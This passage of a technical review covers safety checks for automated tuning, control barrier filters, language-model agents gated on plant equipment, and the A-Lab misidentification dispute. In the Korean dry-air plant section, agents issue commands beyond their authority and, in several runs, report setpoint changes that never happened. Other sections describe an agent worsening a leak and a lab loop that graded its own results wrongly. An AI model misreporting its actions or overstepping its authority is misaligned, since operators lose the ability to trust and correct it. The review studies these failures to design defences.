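| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8 |
| New formula, norm assumed 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8 |
| New formula, correct norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82.5 |
| New formula, norm assumed 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 76.7 |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9 |

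The new formula is safe if the user knows the norm. Guessing too low brings the violations back, and guessing too high leaves most runs stuck at the start. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to work out the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge, and a plant engineer would have no intuition for whether 10 or 20 was the cautious choice.

How serious this is depends on what else protects the machine. At HIPA, a wrongly certified setting usually leads only to a restart, because the interlocks work independently of the optimizer, so a rule of thumb that avoids most violations is useful there. Fiedler and colleagues accept that such rules can be useful, but they call the result cautious optimization and do not consider it suitable for hard safety limits. Relying on interlocks has a drawback even when they work well. If 4% of runs broke a limit and operators tuned the machine daily, the optimizer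 would trigger the interlocks about 14 times a year.

### Safety from slope and noise alone

Their repair, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It certifies a setting x′ only if

(reading at x) + E + L · |x − x′| ≤ 1

where E is the largest possible error in a reading. With a reading of 0.5 at setting 2, L = 0.2 and E = 0.05, the region extends to 4.25. The proof is short. The true loss at setting 2 is at most 0.55, and over 2.25 units it can rise by at most 0.45. If L and E are right, the limit therefore holds with certainty. The Gaussian process still chooses among the certified settings, so an engineer can adjust β to speed up the search without affecting safety.

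A setting with a true loss of 0.98 can still produce a reading of 1.03 and stop the beam. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to prevent such false alarms. In the example, this would move the edge back to 4.

LoSBO has a perfect score in the table partly because the researchers calculated L from the artificial test signals and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. If L is 0.2 and the true slope is 0.4, the loss at 4.25 could reach 1.45, almost as bad as SafeOpt's failure in the earlier example. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation. That may work for a simple mechanical system, but accelerator teams experiment on the live machine largely because their simulations are not good enough. Measuring the slope instead requires trials, which also have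 to be safe.

LoSBO is still the better basis for a safety argument, because people can look for evidence against a claim such as "this loss rises by at most 0.2 per amp."

### Recent trials

Two recent projects rely mainly on keeping the optimizer close to settings that already work. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kato and Mitsuka, 2025) describes tuning the injection of particles into the storage rings of SuperKEKB, a collider in Japan, during test operations in late 2024. Kato and Mitsuka chose just three settings to tune, partly because these carried a low risk of damaging equipment. Experienced operators helped set the width of the search region. After 10 random trials and 30 chosen by the optimizer, the software moved the region to the best point and repeated the process up to three times.

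The software also adjusts the magnets gradually. In one test the beam's vertical position could vary by 0.02 mm, and crossing that range took 14 steps. The share of injected particles that the ring captured rose by up to 32%. Kato and Mitsuka thought ordinary fluctuations could explain a rise of at most 8% to 10%.

This procedure relies on the operators' experience that small changes around a stable setting do not cause sudden losses. It does not certify any setting as safe. SafeOpt's proof would suit SuperKEKB poorly anyway, because the machine's best settings shift unpredictably over a few hours, and settings that worked before often perform worse when operators return to them.

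In *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026) describe a tuning method at TRIUMF in Canada that splits the work between a physics model and an optimizer. The model calculates the focusing magnet settings in seconds, and Bayesian optimization adjusts only the steering, where unknown misalignments make the model unreliable. The software works within limits on each device and on how fast settings may change, and loss interlocks remain in place. In three case studies, this method needed one-sixth to one-quarter as many trials as optimizing everything at once, and on average well over 90% of the beam got through. Physicists can also compare the model with the running machine to detect when one of the two has changed.

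Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, also call the large jumps of standard Bayesian optimization potentially unsafe. They use Bayesian optimization only to find a good region of settings, then switch to extremum seeking, which makes small test changes and follows those that improve the result. On the real accelerator at the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center, the combination cut losses at the end of the section they tuned by about 25%.

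Operators have to supervise Bayesian optimization and extremum seeking differently. Bayesian optimization can stop after half an hour and leave fixed magnet settings that people can check. Extremum seeking has to keep changing the settings to follow a drifting machine, so its limits must hold for as long as it runs.

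## Checking each command before the equipment moves

SafeOpt estimates whether a setting will be safe once the equipment has settled. But the equipment can also break a limit before it settles, and a command that was harmless an hour ago may be dangerous now. A safety filter therefore checks each command against the equipment's present state. The filter can stay fixed while the controller keeps learning.

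*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal from a group of Chinese institutes for self-driving laboratories, combines three kinds of check. Operating limits define the states the equipment may be in, a control barrier function restricts how fast the equipment may approach those limits, and a simulation tests each operation before it runs. The barrier function provides the mathematical guarantee, and a heated vessel with one limit can illustrate how it works.

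### A heater that slows down near the limit

The vessel stands in a 20 °C room and must not exceed 100 °C. Its temperature T changes each minute by

T′ = −0.02 · (T − 20) + 0.5u

where u is the heater power in kilowatts and the first term is heat lost to the room. The margin to the limit is h = 100 − T. The barrier condition lets the margin shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it:

h′ ≥ −γh

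With γ = 0.1 per minute, the vessel may warm by at most 0.5 °C a minute when it is 5 °C below the limit, and not at all at the limit.

The condition guarantees safety because it prevents h · e^(γt) from decreasing. Its derivative is e^(γt) · (h′ + γh), which is never negative. The margin at time t is therefore at least h(0) · e^(−γt), so a vessel that starts below 100 °C can approach the limit but never cross it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves a more general version of this result.

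Since h′ = −T′, the condition for the vessel becomes

−0.02 · (T − 20) + 0.5u ≤ 0.1 · (100 − T), or u ≤ 19.2 − 0.16T

Suppose the controller requests 10 kW at 95 °C, which would heat the vessel past 100 °C in about a minute and a half. The filter cuts the request to 4 kW. At 100 °C the cap is 3.2 kW, just enough to replace the heat lost to the room. A request for 3 kW passes unchanged at either temperature.

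A smaller γ makes the filter reduce power earlier. At 0.1, it starts trimming a 10 kW request at 57.5 °C, which makes heating slow. At 0.5, it allows the full request until about 93 °C, but it then has to recalculate often. If it checks only every five minutes, it allows 8 kW at 95 °C, and the vessel is at 107 °C by the next check. With γ = 0.1 and the same interval, the vessel reaches 97 °C. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that its proof assumes continuous measurement and control, whereas laboratory software issues separate commands.

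### The smallest correction

For equipment with several actuators, the filter looks for the safe command closest to the requested one:

minimize ‖u − u_requested‖², subject to the barrier condition for every limit

If the equipment follows x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, the barrier conditions are linear in u, so a computer can solve this quickly. With one heater, the answer is the lower of the request and the cap.

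With two actuators, which command is "closest" depends on the units. Suppose the vessel also has cooling water, and each litre per minute lowers T′ by 0.25. The controller again requests 10 kW at 95 °C, with no water. If the software measures water in litres per minute, the smallest correction is to 5.2 kW and 2.4 litres per minute. If it measures water in cubic metres per minute, the smallest correction leaves the heater at almost 10 kW and raises the water flow to about 12 litres per minute. Both commands satisfy the barrier condition, but the second depends far more on the water supply. Engineers therefore have to decide how heavily to weight a change in each actuator.

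The method also requires that in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies the barrier condition. The vessel meets this requirement because turning the heater off always satisfies the condition, as long as the heater is the only source of heat.

### A reaction missing from the model

Now let the contents react and warm the vessel by another 2 °C a minute, and suppose the filter's model leaves this out. At 100 °C the filter still allows 3.2 kW, and the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute. Even with the heater off, it rises:

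T′ = −0.02 · (100 − 20) + 2 = +0.4 °C per minute

If the reaction gave off heat at a constant rate, the vessel would settle at 120 °C. Many reactions speed up as they get hotter, so a real vessel might not settle.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, when there are disturbances, the guarantee holds only for a relaxed version of the safe set. In the vessel, the limit is relaxed by the disturbance divided by γ, or 2/0.1 = 20 °C, so a filter meant to enforce a limit of 100 °C enforces one of 120 °C.

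With the reaction added to its model, the filter correctly turns the heater off at 95 °C, but above that temperature no heater setting satisfies the condition. To hold 100 °C, the vessel needs cooling of at least 0.4 °C a minute, equivalent to 0.8 kW. If the cooling valve is already fully open, or the water has failed, the filter can do nothing more to cool the vessel. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) notes that a temperature setpoint can likewise be within its permitted range but unreachable because the cooling is at its maximum.

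The vessel therefore needs a separate trip with its own thermometer, and the trip has to act on the reaction as well as the heater. If it only cut the heater at 100 °C, the reaction would keep warming the vessel. The trip could also open an emergency cooling supply or stop the feed of a reactant.

### Simplex and shielding

The idea of guarding a complex, untrusted system with a simple, trusted one is older than barrier functions. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on running equipment. The new controller is normally in control, but a monitor can switch to a simple, well-tested one, as with the fallbacks for adaptive loops.

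The hard part is timing the switch to the simple controller. Suppose that controller turns off the vessel's heater and starts emergency cooling, which takes three minutes to begin working. With the reaction running, switching at 98.5 °C keeps the vessel below 100 °C, but switching at 99 °C is too late.

Shielding came from computer science in the 2010s. Software uses a simplified model and a formal safety rule to work out in advance which actions are safe in each state, and the shield blocks the others. Suppose the vessel without the reaction has a heater with settings of 0, 5 and 10 kW, and the controller chooses a setting once a minute. A shield that divides the temperature into 5 °C bands could allow 10 kW between 90 and 95 °C, because turning the heater off a minute later would still keep the vessel safe. Above 95 °C it would allow only 0 kW.

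A barrier filter adjusts a command, whereas Simplex switches to a different controller and a shield removes some of the controller's options. Barrier filters have so far been used mainly in machines that move. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) lists cars, quadrotors and walking robots. The equations of motion for a quadrotor are well known, but a laboratory trying out new reactions often has no equivalent equations for them.

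### What the laboratory proposal adds

A filter can reduce a heater's power from one minute to the next, but it cannot take back a catalyst that a robot has already poured in. *Safe-SDL* therefore treats each operation like a database transaction:

1. The planning software submits the change it wants and its reasons.
2. The system reserves the equipment, so that no other program can use it, and records the sensor readings.
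3. A simulation runs the whole operation, including the states it passes through on the way.
4. The system compares the simulated path with the operating limits.
5. The hardware carries out the operation, and stops if the measurements depart too far from the prediction.
6. The system confirms that the result matches the request and releases the equipment.

In the main example, a planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the system rejects the command, and the planner changes it to dropwise addition over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention but gives no date or measured temperatures.

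The proposal reports no experiments of its own and leaves deployment results to future versions. Its case studies interpret systems that other groups built, such as Osprey, which requires a person to approve a plan before any hardware moves. Its evidence that laboratories need such checks comes largely from LabSafety Bench, a test of how well language models recognize laboratory hazards. None of this measures how many dangerous commands the checks would miss or how many useful experiments they would block. The mathematics of barrier functions is sound under its assumptions, but it is unclear whether a given laboratory meets them.

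*Safe-SDL* argues that no single failure can cause harm because the checks form independent layers. But the layers may share a model of the reaction. In the catalyst example, the single addition would pass a simulation that left out the reaction heat, and a barrier function built on the same model would then offer no protection. The comparison with databases also fails here, because the addition cannot be undone the way a failed transaction can.

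The proposal would give a laboratory more autonomy, typically after hundreds of operations without an incident. But 300 operations without an incident establish with 95% confidence only that the incident rate is below 1%. A laboratory that performs 50 operations a day could still have an incident about every two days. The proposal also suggests research into operating limits that widen with experience. These would be useful for exploring new chemistry, but they would make the filter another learning component, and each change to it would need approval.

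### The same words in two different states

Much of the recent interest in command checks is due to language models that operate plant equipment. An operator or another program gives the model a goal in words, and the model proposes commands. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) mentions a spray-coating machine on which a language model changes values with no safety check between the model and the controller.

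One experiment tested whether language models could do the checking themselves. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable only when the light curtain, a beam that detects someone reaching into the machine, is unbroken. The test had 15 commands, each given in two machine states that required opposite answers. A model got credit for a command only if it answered correctly in both states.

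Four models with 7 to 24 billion parameters received the command alone, then the command with the safety rules, and finally the command with both the rules and the current machine state. Without the state, none could reliably tell the two cases apart, because the inputs were identical. With the state, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. A larger model might do better with the state, but it still couldn't reliably tell the cases apart without it.

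Given only the command, one model refused all 50 cases in the wider set and scored 66% on ordinary accuracy, while another allowed them all and scored 34%. Neither model distinguished safe commands from unsafe ones, and their scores differed only because the set contained more unsafe cases. A simple program that applied the rules to the state got every case right, but Taukoor and colleagues had used the same rules to define the right answers. They did not run any of the commands on real or simulated equipment.

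### A gate that misses the start of a drift

A check can use the full state of the equipment and still simulate too little of the future. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested such a check on a simulated 40-stage distillation column. Every five minutes, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed purity targets for the top and bottom products, and an MPC layer steered the column toward them. Before each change, a gate simulated the next 30 minutes from a copy of the column's state and checked the results against nine limits. If the simulation broke a limit, the gate substituted the last targets it had accepted, or the run ended if there were none.

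The gate checked 1,839 proposals in 200 runs and blocked 590. In 318 of these blocks, it replaced an off-target proposal with the specified purity. In another 221, it blocked a proposal that already matched the specified purity and substituted the same value, so nothing changed. The remaining 51 blocks ended the run.

Setting the target purity of the top product at its upper limit, 99%, caused 534 of the blocks. Normal control often settled a few hundredths of a percentage point above the target, which put the column over the limit. Under one set of feed conditions, the specified target itself failed the check, so all 50 runs ended at the first proposal. Rosenthal recommends setting the target slightly below the limit.

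In 6 of 10 runs without the gate, the language model also made an error of its own. After a 20% rise in feed at one operating point, it began to treat the disturbed purity as the new target and followed it away from the specification. With the gate, the total error in the worst runs fell from 11.5 to 0.8 on the study's scale. However, the gate accepted the first steps of each drift because each new target looked harmless over the next 30 minutes. By the time it intervened, the last accepted target had also drifted, so substituting it could not bring the column back to specification.

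The gate intercepted every proposal that was unsafe in its simulation, but this is true by definition, as Rosenthal points out. The simulation was also an exact copy of the "plant", so it could not omit a reaction or model a valve incorrectly. Even with these advantages, the experiment gives little reason to use a language model for routine control. Without the gate, the language model was about ten times worse than ordinary MPC at handling feed disturbances, although it was better at bringing the column to its target from unusual starting conditions.

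### Limits on cumulative change, on real equipment

A limit on cumulative change can stop a slow drift without any prediction. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) used one on a real plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies a test chamber with very dry air of the kind industrial dry rooms require, and several research groups use its commercial equipment daily.

Every command from the language-model agent went through a fixed program, which checked in order whether

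- the run allowed changes to that setpoint;
- the new value was within its permitted range;
- a person had recently changed something on the plant;
- the change respected limits on step size, hourly change and cumulative change, and a minimum wait since the last one.

The program then wrote the value, read it back and logged the command. Five refusals in a row ended the run.

The agents knew the goal but not which setpoint they were allowed to change. In eight runs they had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber, and in six they had to raise the chamber's temperature by about 0.6 °C. They reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. The program rejected 25 of their 61 commands: 15 for using the wrong setpoint, 9 for exceeding the cumulative limit and 1 for making too large a step.

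The refused commands were not necessarily dangerous. Eleven of them concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply air. But the agents often issued commands beyond their authority, and without the program these commands would have gone straight to the controller.

The cumulative limit gave a bound that people can check by hand. Each degree on the supply-air setpoint warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 °C, and the program allowed a total change of 3 °C, so an agent that used its whole allowance could warm the chamber by only about half a degree. Such rules ignore circumstances, however, and still permit a step when a fan has failed unless someone has written a rule about fans. The evidence is also limited, because the goals were mild and 14 runs without reported damage are compatible with damage in up to 19% of runs.

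In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes that had not happened. One agent issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes, including four with values it claimed to have read back. When it saw that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. An operator who supervised this agent through its messages would have been misled, so Joo and Kim recommend relying on the program's log instead.

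### Whether checking improves the outcome

A plant in trouble may need someone to act, so blocking commands is not a goal in itself. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of handling an agent's proposals on their simulated reactor and distillation column. They used 20 scenarios with faults such as failed pumps, a leaking drum and lost cooling. Without an agent, the protective interlocks stopped the plant in 18 of the 20.

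The agent could change setpoints or start spare equipment but could not bypass the interlocks. Five arrangements for checking its commands were compared. The first required only that a command be valid. The second used another call to the same language model to judge the command. The third simulated the plant 30 minutes ahead. The fourth used rules to check whether the agent had cited real measurements, named the hazard, followed procedure and stayed within its authority. The fifth added a simulation to those rules. *ADMITBench* (2026), which sets out gates of this kind, states that it is not a safety certificate.

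| Plant stops in 20 scenarios | No further check | Language-model judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding only at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

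The agents prevented many stops even without a further check, mostly by starting a spare pump. Checks helped most when the agent kept intervening or when the model was very small, but the language-model judge made results worse in both cases. None of the 500 runs was repeated, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance.

Some interventions did harm. During a leak, an unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 if the agent had done nothing. The simulation-based check led instead to a lower feed rate and less demand on the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended. A range check would not have caught the harmful setpoint, because it was within the permitted range.

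In four scenarios with lost cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. The same was true of the vessel with an unmodelled reaction. A combination of actions might have worked. If none would, the right response is to call for help or shut down in an orderly way, but an agent rewarded only for keeping the plant running has little reason to do either.

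The simulated plant also paused while the agent and the checks ran. With Mistral 7B and the simulation-based check, an average decision took almost seven minutes on the researchers' hardware. The plant stopped about seven minutes after the failure of the pump that returns liquid to the column. Detecting that fault took two minutes in a separate test, so on a real plant an average decision would have come too late. GPT-5 nano took about two minutes with the same check, which leaves some time to act. However, a real check would also have to work with an imperfect copy of the plant.

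### Changing an agent without retraining it

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while it operates a plant, as in a frozen policy, but its behaviour also depends on the text it receives. When Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction, the proportion of runs in which the model followed the disturbed purity fell from 6 in 10 to zero. At the Korean plant, staff add lessons from the operating journal to the text the agent reads. In two diagnosis tasks, removing the relevant lesson lowered the agents' scores by about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is roughly full marks.

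Edits to this text therefore need review, just as changes to a controller's reward do. The supplier of a hosted model may also change the model without notice. Vyas and colleagues advise plants to keep the model version fixed, log it with every decision, and replay recorded faults after each update. They would accept the update based on the external check's verdicts, regardless of how the agent words its answers. A single replay is weak evidence, however, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently the next time.

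## The A-Lab: when an autonomous laboratory misreads its own results

Safety filters that block dangerous commands can't detect when a laboratory misinterprets its results. The A-Lab, at the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, bakes mixed powders into crystalline materials, and its software identifies the products from X-ray measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days and called them novel. Outside chemists then examined the same X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

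### From predicted crystal to next recipe

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of crystals with calculated stabilities. The team chose crystals that should be stable or nearly so and that had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of known crystals. They also excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and anything likely to react with air. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the corrected and retitled version of the paper, describe what happens to each target:

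1. A model trained on about 33,000 published procedures proposes up to five sets of starting powders, by analogy with similar materials. A second model predicts a temperature.
2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, hold them at that temperature for four hours, and grind the product.
3. An instrument scans the product with X-rays for eight minutes.
4. A neural network identifies the compounds in the sample, and a fitting program estimates how much of each is present.
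5. If the target makes up more than half of the sample, work on it stops. Otherwise a planning algorithm picks another recipe, until none are left.

The planner infers from each sample which pairs of substances have reacted. It stores those reactions and skips recipes whose outcome they already predict. When the first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ stalled at two compounds that had almost no energy to gain by reacting further, the planner found a route through a different intermediate, which raised the yield by about 70%.

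The neural network for each target stayed fixed once trained. But the database of reactions grew during the campaign and influenced later recipes without anyone's approval, so the laboratory as a whole was learning online.

### How a pattern can mislead

The atoms in a crystal form regularly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from these layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, which Bragg's law gives:

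2d · sin θ = λ

Here d is the spacing, λ is the wavelength, and the peak appears at an angle of 2θ from the original beam. A spacing of 4.20 ångströms and a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms put the peak at 21.1°. The peak positions therefore give the spacings. The peak heights depend on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

To identify a powder, software assumes that certain compounds are present, calculates the pattern they would produce, and adjusts their proportions and dimensions until it resembles the measured one. This is Rietveld refinement. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

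R = √[ Σ w · (measured − calculated)² / Σ w · measured² ]

where the sums run over all the angles and w is a weight. A low R means that the assumed compounds could explain the pattern. Other compounds might explain it just as well.

For example, the Materials Project predicts that magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, forms an ordered crystal, in which layers where half the metal atoms are nickel alternate with layers that have no nickel. In a disordered crystal the two metals are mixed at random, so every layer is on average a quarter nickel. Reflections from neighbouring layers then cancel exactly at 21.1°, and no peak appears. In the ordered crystal the layers differ, so the cancellation is incomplete and a peak remains. The A-Lab team's sample had no peak at 21.1°.

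A missing peak can disprove a model but hardly affect R. Suppose a pattern has ten peaks of height 100, and a model fits them exactly but also predicts an eleventh, of height 5, that is absent. With equal weights, R is only 1.6%. This wrong model scores better than one that has the right peaks but gets all ten heights wrong by 5%, which gives an R of 5%.

X-rays sometimes barely distinguish the alternatives. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so swapping them hardly changes the pattern. Peaks also overlap in mixtures, and Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) note in *Dara* that several combinations of compounds can then fit one pattern.

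### What the critics found

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the 41 compounds that the A-Lab had reported and two more that its team had obtained by reheating samples. They had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs and do not claim that their fits are definitive.

In 36 of the 43 cases, the target supposedly made up at least half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem in 35 of these cases, and often more than one.

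| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The team had fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| There was no evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound had already been reported | 3 |

Five of the compounds were lead antimony oxides related to the pigment Naples yellow. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would have revealed order lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

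Leeman and colleagues accepted that three compounds had probably formed as predicted, a success rate of 5%. All three had appeared in the literature between 2021 and 2023, so none was a discovery.

The mistake about novelty began with the list of targets. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, and many known disordered compounds are missing from the ICSD. An ordered version of a known disordered compound can therefore look new. People also contributed to the analysis errors. When the automated fit was poor, the team sometimes fitted a disordered structure by hand and still counted the result as a success.

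### The reply and the correction

Chemistry World reported that Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, posted more data in December 2023 and argued that it confirmed the syntheses. He conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", according to Chemistry in Australia. His team maintained that the system can at least quickly prove that a substance can be made. Leeman and colleagues rejected this because the data could support the opposite conclusion in at least 40 of the 43 cases.

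*Author Correction*, the formal correction by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, followed in 2026. It removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 57 targets and 40 reported successes. The team refitted the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40. (The 36 in the critique is a separate count.) The other four were inconclusive because known compounds could also account for the patterns. Reviewers for *Nature*, which had published the original paper, assessed the new analysis.

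The correction also changed the claim of novelty. The original paper stated that, to the team's knowledge, no one had reported synthesizing 52 of the 58 targets. In the corrected version, the team acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of them. The team now uses "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform and has removed the word from the title.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Under the corrected paper's criterion, a disordered version of a target counts if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure. MgTi₂NiO₆ could therefore be a success even if the sample was the known disordered compound, as Leeman and colleagues think likely. They object that order affects magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, so making the disordered version does not confirm the prediction. Their stricter standard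 is better for judging a claim of discovery, though the looser one is reasonable for testing whether robots can follow a recipe.

Some of the dispute is factual and still open. The confirmation used the original X-ray patterns, so it could not add information they lacked. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) still describes the success rate as disputed.

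Their own experiment shows how easily people can make the same mistakes. They tried to make 34 compounds listed in three databases as stable or nearly so, and compared ordered and disordered models with the data. Four samples formed ordered structures that nobody had reported, and ten formed disordered relatives of the predicted structures. The team learned only from a later literature search that three other targets were already known. The targets were mostly metallic compounds, while the A-Lab made oxides and phosphates, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

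### A loop that grades its own work

The A-Lab's fitting program was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reducing R. According to Szymanski and colleagues' supplement to the corrected paper, the program was trained on eight patterns from samples of a single compound and tested on three mixtures of two other known compounds. It estimated their proportions fairly accurately, but the test could not show how often the program would accept a compound that was not there.

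In a loop like this, a false success ends the search. Suppose a target is impossible to make, and the software has a 5% chance of wrongly finding it in any one sample. The A-Lab tried about six recipes per target. Six attempts give a 26% chance of at least one false success, about five times the chance with a single attempt.

Ba₂ZrSnO₆ may be a real example. The A-Lab reported that the target made up more than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues fitted the diffraction pattern better with a mixture of leftover starting powders and two known compounds. One of those compounds, a disordered version of the target, made up only 21% of the mixture. If they are right, the loop stopped when it should have continued.

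Errors in identification can also misdirect the search. Suppose the network mistakes a known compound for the target. A recipe that yields 45% of that compound then scores higher than one that yields 30%. The planner will favour the reactions that produce the compound, so its recipes will yield steadily more of the wrong substance even though the optimizer is working correctly.

The mistake can also enter the planner's stored reactions. One of them is recorded as producing KMn₃O₆, but Leeman and colleagues think the sample was more likely a known compound such as K₀.₃MnO₂. According to the supplement, the planner will be less efficient if the software cannot fully identify a product. A confident but wrong identification is worse than an incomplete one, because the planner may use it to rule out recipes that would have worked.

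A jammed rack halts the robots and alerts a student at night, as Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes, but a wrong match triggers no alarm, and the furnaces and robots carry on normally. A faulty water sensor posed a similar risk for the cooling controller BCOOLER.

There is less evidence that the A-Lab optimized towards such errors. Of the 36 successes in the corrected paper, 30 came from the initial recipes, before any optimization by the planner. The critique is mainly evidence that the lab graded its results wrongly, and it is unknown how far those grades misdirected later experiments.

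### Independent checks and their cost

A second instrument can supply information that the diffraction pattern lacks. An electron microscope with an X-ray detector can measure the elements in individual grains, which helps distinguish a mixture of two oxides from one compound containing both metals. It usually can't show whether the atoms within a grain are ordered. Neutron diffraction sometimes can, for elements that scatter X-rays similarly, but it requires a reactor or an accelerator, so it is practical only for a few important samples.

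The A-Lab could have made better use of its existing instrument with little delay. The 353 samples in the corrected paper needed about 47 hours of scanning in a campaign of 408 hours. Scanning each sample for an hour would have taken 353 hours, which still fits within the campaign, although loading would use up some of the remaining time. The delay for each sample would also be modest, because heating to 900 °C and holding for four hours already takes about seven hours in total. Longer scans show weak peaks more clearly, and starting the scans below 9° would have covered the missing peak for MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄. Neither change would do much to separate tin from antimony.

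Human analysis is slower. If an expert needs two hours per pattern, analysing all 353 would take about 18 working weeks, and analysing the 40 reported successes would take two weeks. Leeman and colleagues warn that an autonomous laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if it must wait for people to analyse every sample. Checking only the successes is a sensible compromise for publication, but it misses targets that the software wrongly rejected and leaves errors in the planner's memory.

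The expert should also work blind, with the pattern and the list of elements but not the name of the target. In the A-Lab's re-analysis, the team knew the target. They tested known alternatives, which is the most important safeguard, but a blind analyst has less reason to prefer the target when two explanations fit about equally well.

Staff could measure how often the software reports a false success by slipping in 30 control samples known not to contain the target, including disordered relatives of the target and unreacted powders. This would increase the number of samples by about 8%. If the software found the target in none of the controls, staff could be 95% confident that the false-success rate for samples of that kind was below 10%. However, the A-Lab trains a separate network for each target's chemistry, so controls spread across many targets test the training method more than any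 single network.

Ceder's group has since developed Dara, software that addresses part of the problem. Fei and colleagues describe how it searches combinations of up to five compounds and reports all those that fit well, so that an expert or another instrument can decide between them. Dara is not designed to determine which atoms share a site, so it can report ordered and disordered versions of a compound as possible matches but cannot choose between them. A laboratory could withhold such ambiguous results from the planner and work on other targets until it has a second measurement.

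*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends independent measurements of this kind, and separate counts of attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed compounds. For the A-Lab's first campaign, the counts would be 57 targets attempted, 40 reported and 36 confirmed by the team's own standard. The first two counts came from the 17-day campaign, and the third came more than two years later.

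## Faults and human rescue in self-driving laboratories

The dispute over the A-Lab was about how to interpret results. Physical work can also go wrong before there is a result to interpret, as when a robot draws from an empty vial, drops a tube or delivers three-quarters of a dose. The software that picks the next experiment may never detect the fault, and a person may have to intervene at the bench. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of such faults in a system that lets a language-model agent run experiments over the internet on a robot it cannot see.

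### What the agent cannot vouch for

The agent takes a goal in plain words and writes a program to pursue it. Bayesian optimization usually picks each experiment, the program submits it to the robot, and the agent steps in when a result or fault needs interpreting. Each accepted result updates the optimizer, and the next experiment starts without approval, so the system learns online. The language model stays fixed, but it can rewrite the program during a campaign.

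The longer of two physical tests used RoboChem-Flex, a robot that pushes small slugs of liquid through an illuminated reactor and measures the yield by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). A program called RoBridge, on the robot's own computer, stands between the agent and the hardware. From a distance, the agent can't tell whether the vial in position A1 is full, or even there. RoBridge therefore requires a named person to certify the deck, the area that holds the vials:

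1. The agent fills in a form listing the chemicals, stock solutions and vials it wants.
2. RoBridge rejects the form if, for example, a chemical's registry number contains a typing error or two vials share a position.
3. A window opens on the robot's computer, where nobody can reach it over the network. A technician logs in with a name and PIN.
4. The technician edits the list of vials until it matches what is in the machine, then signs it.

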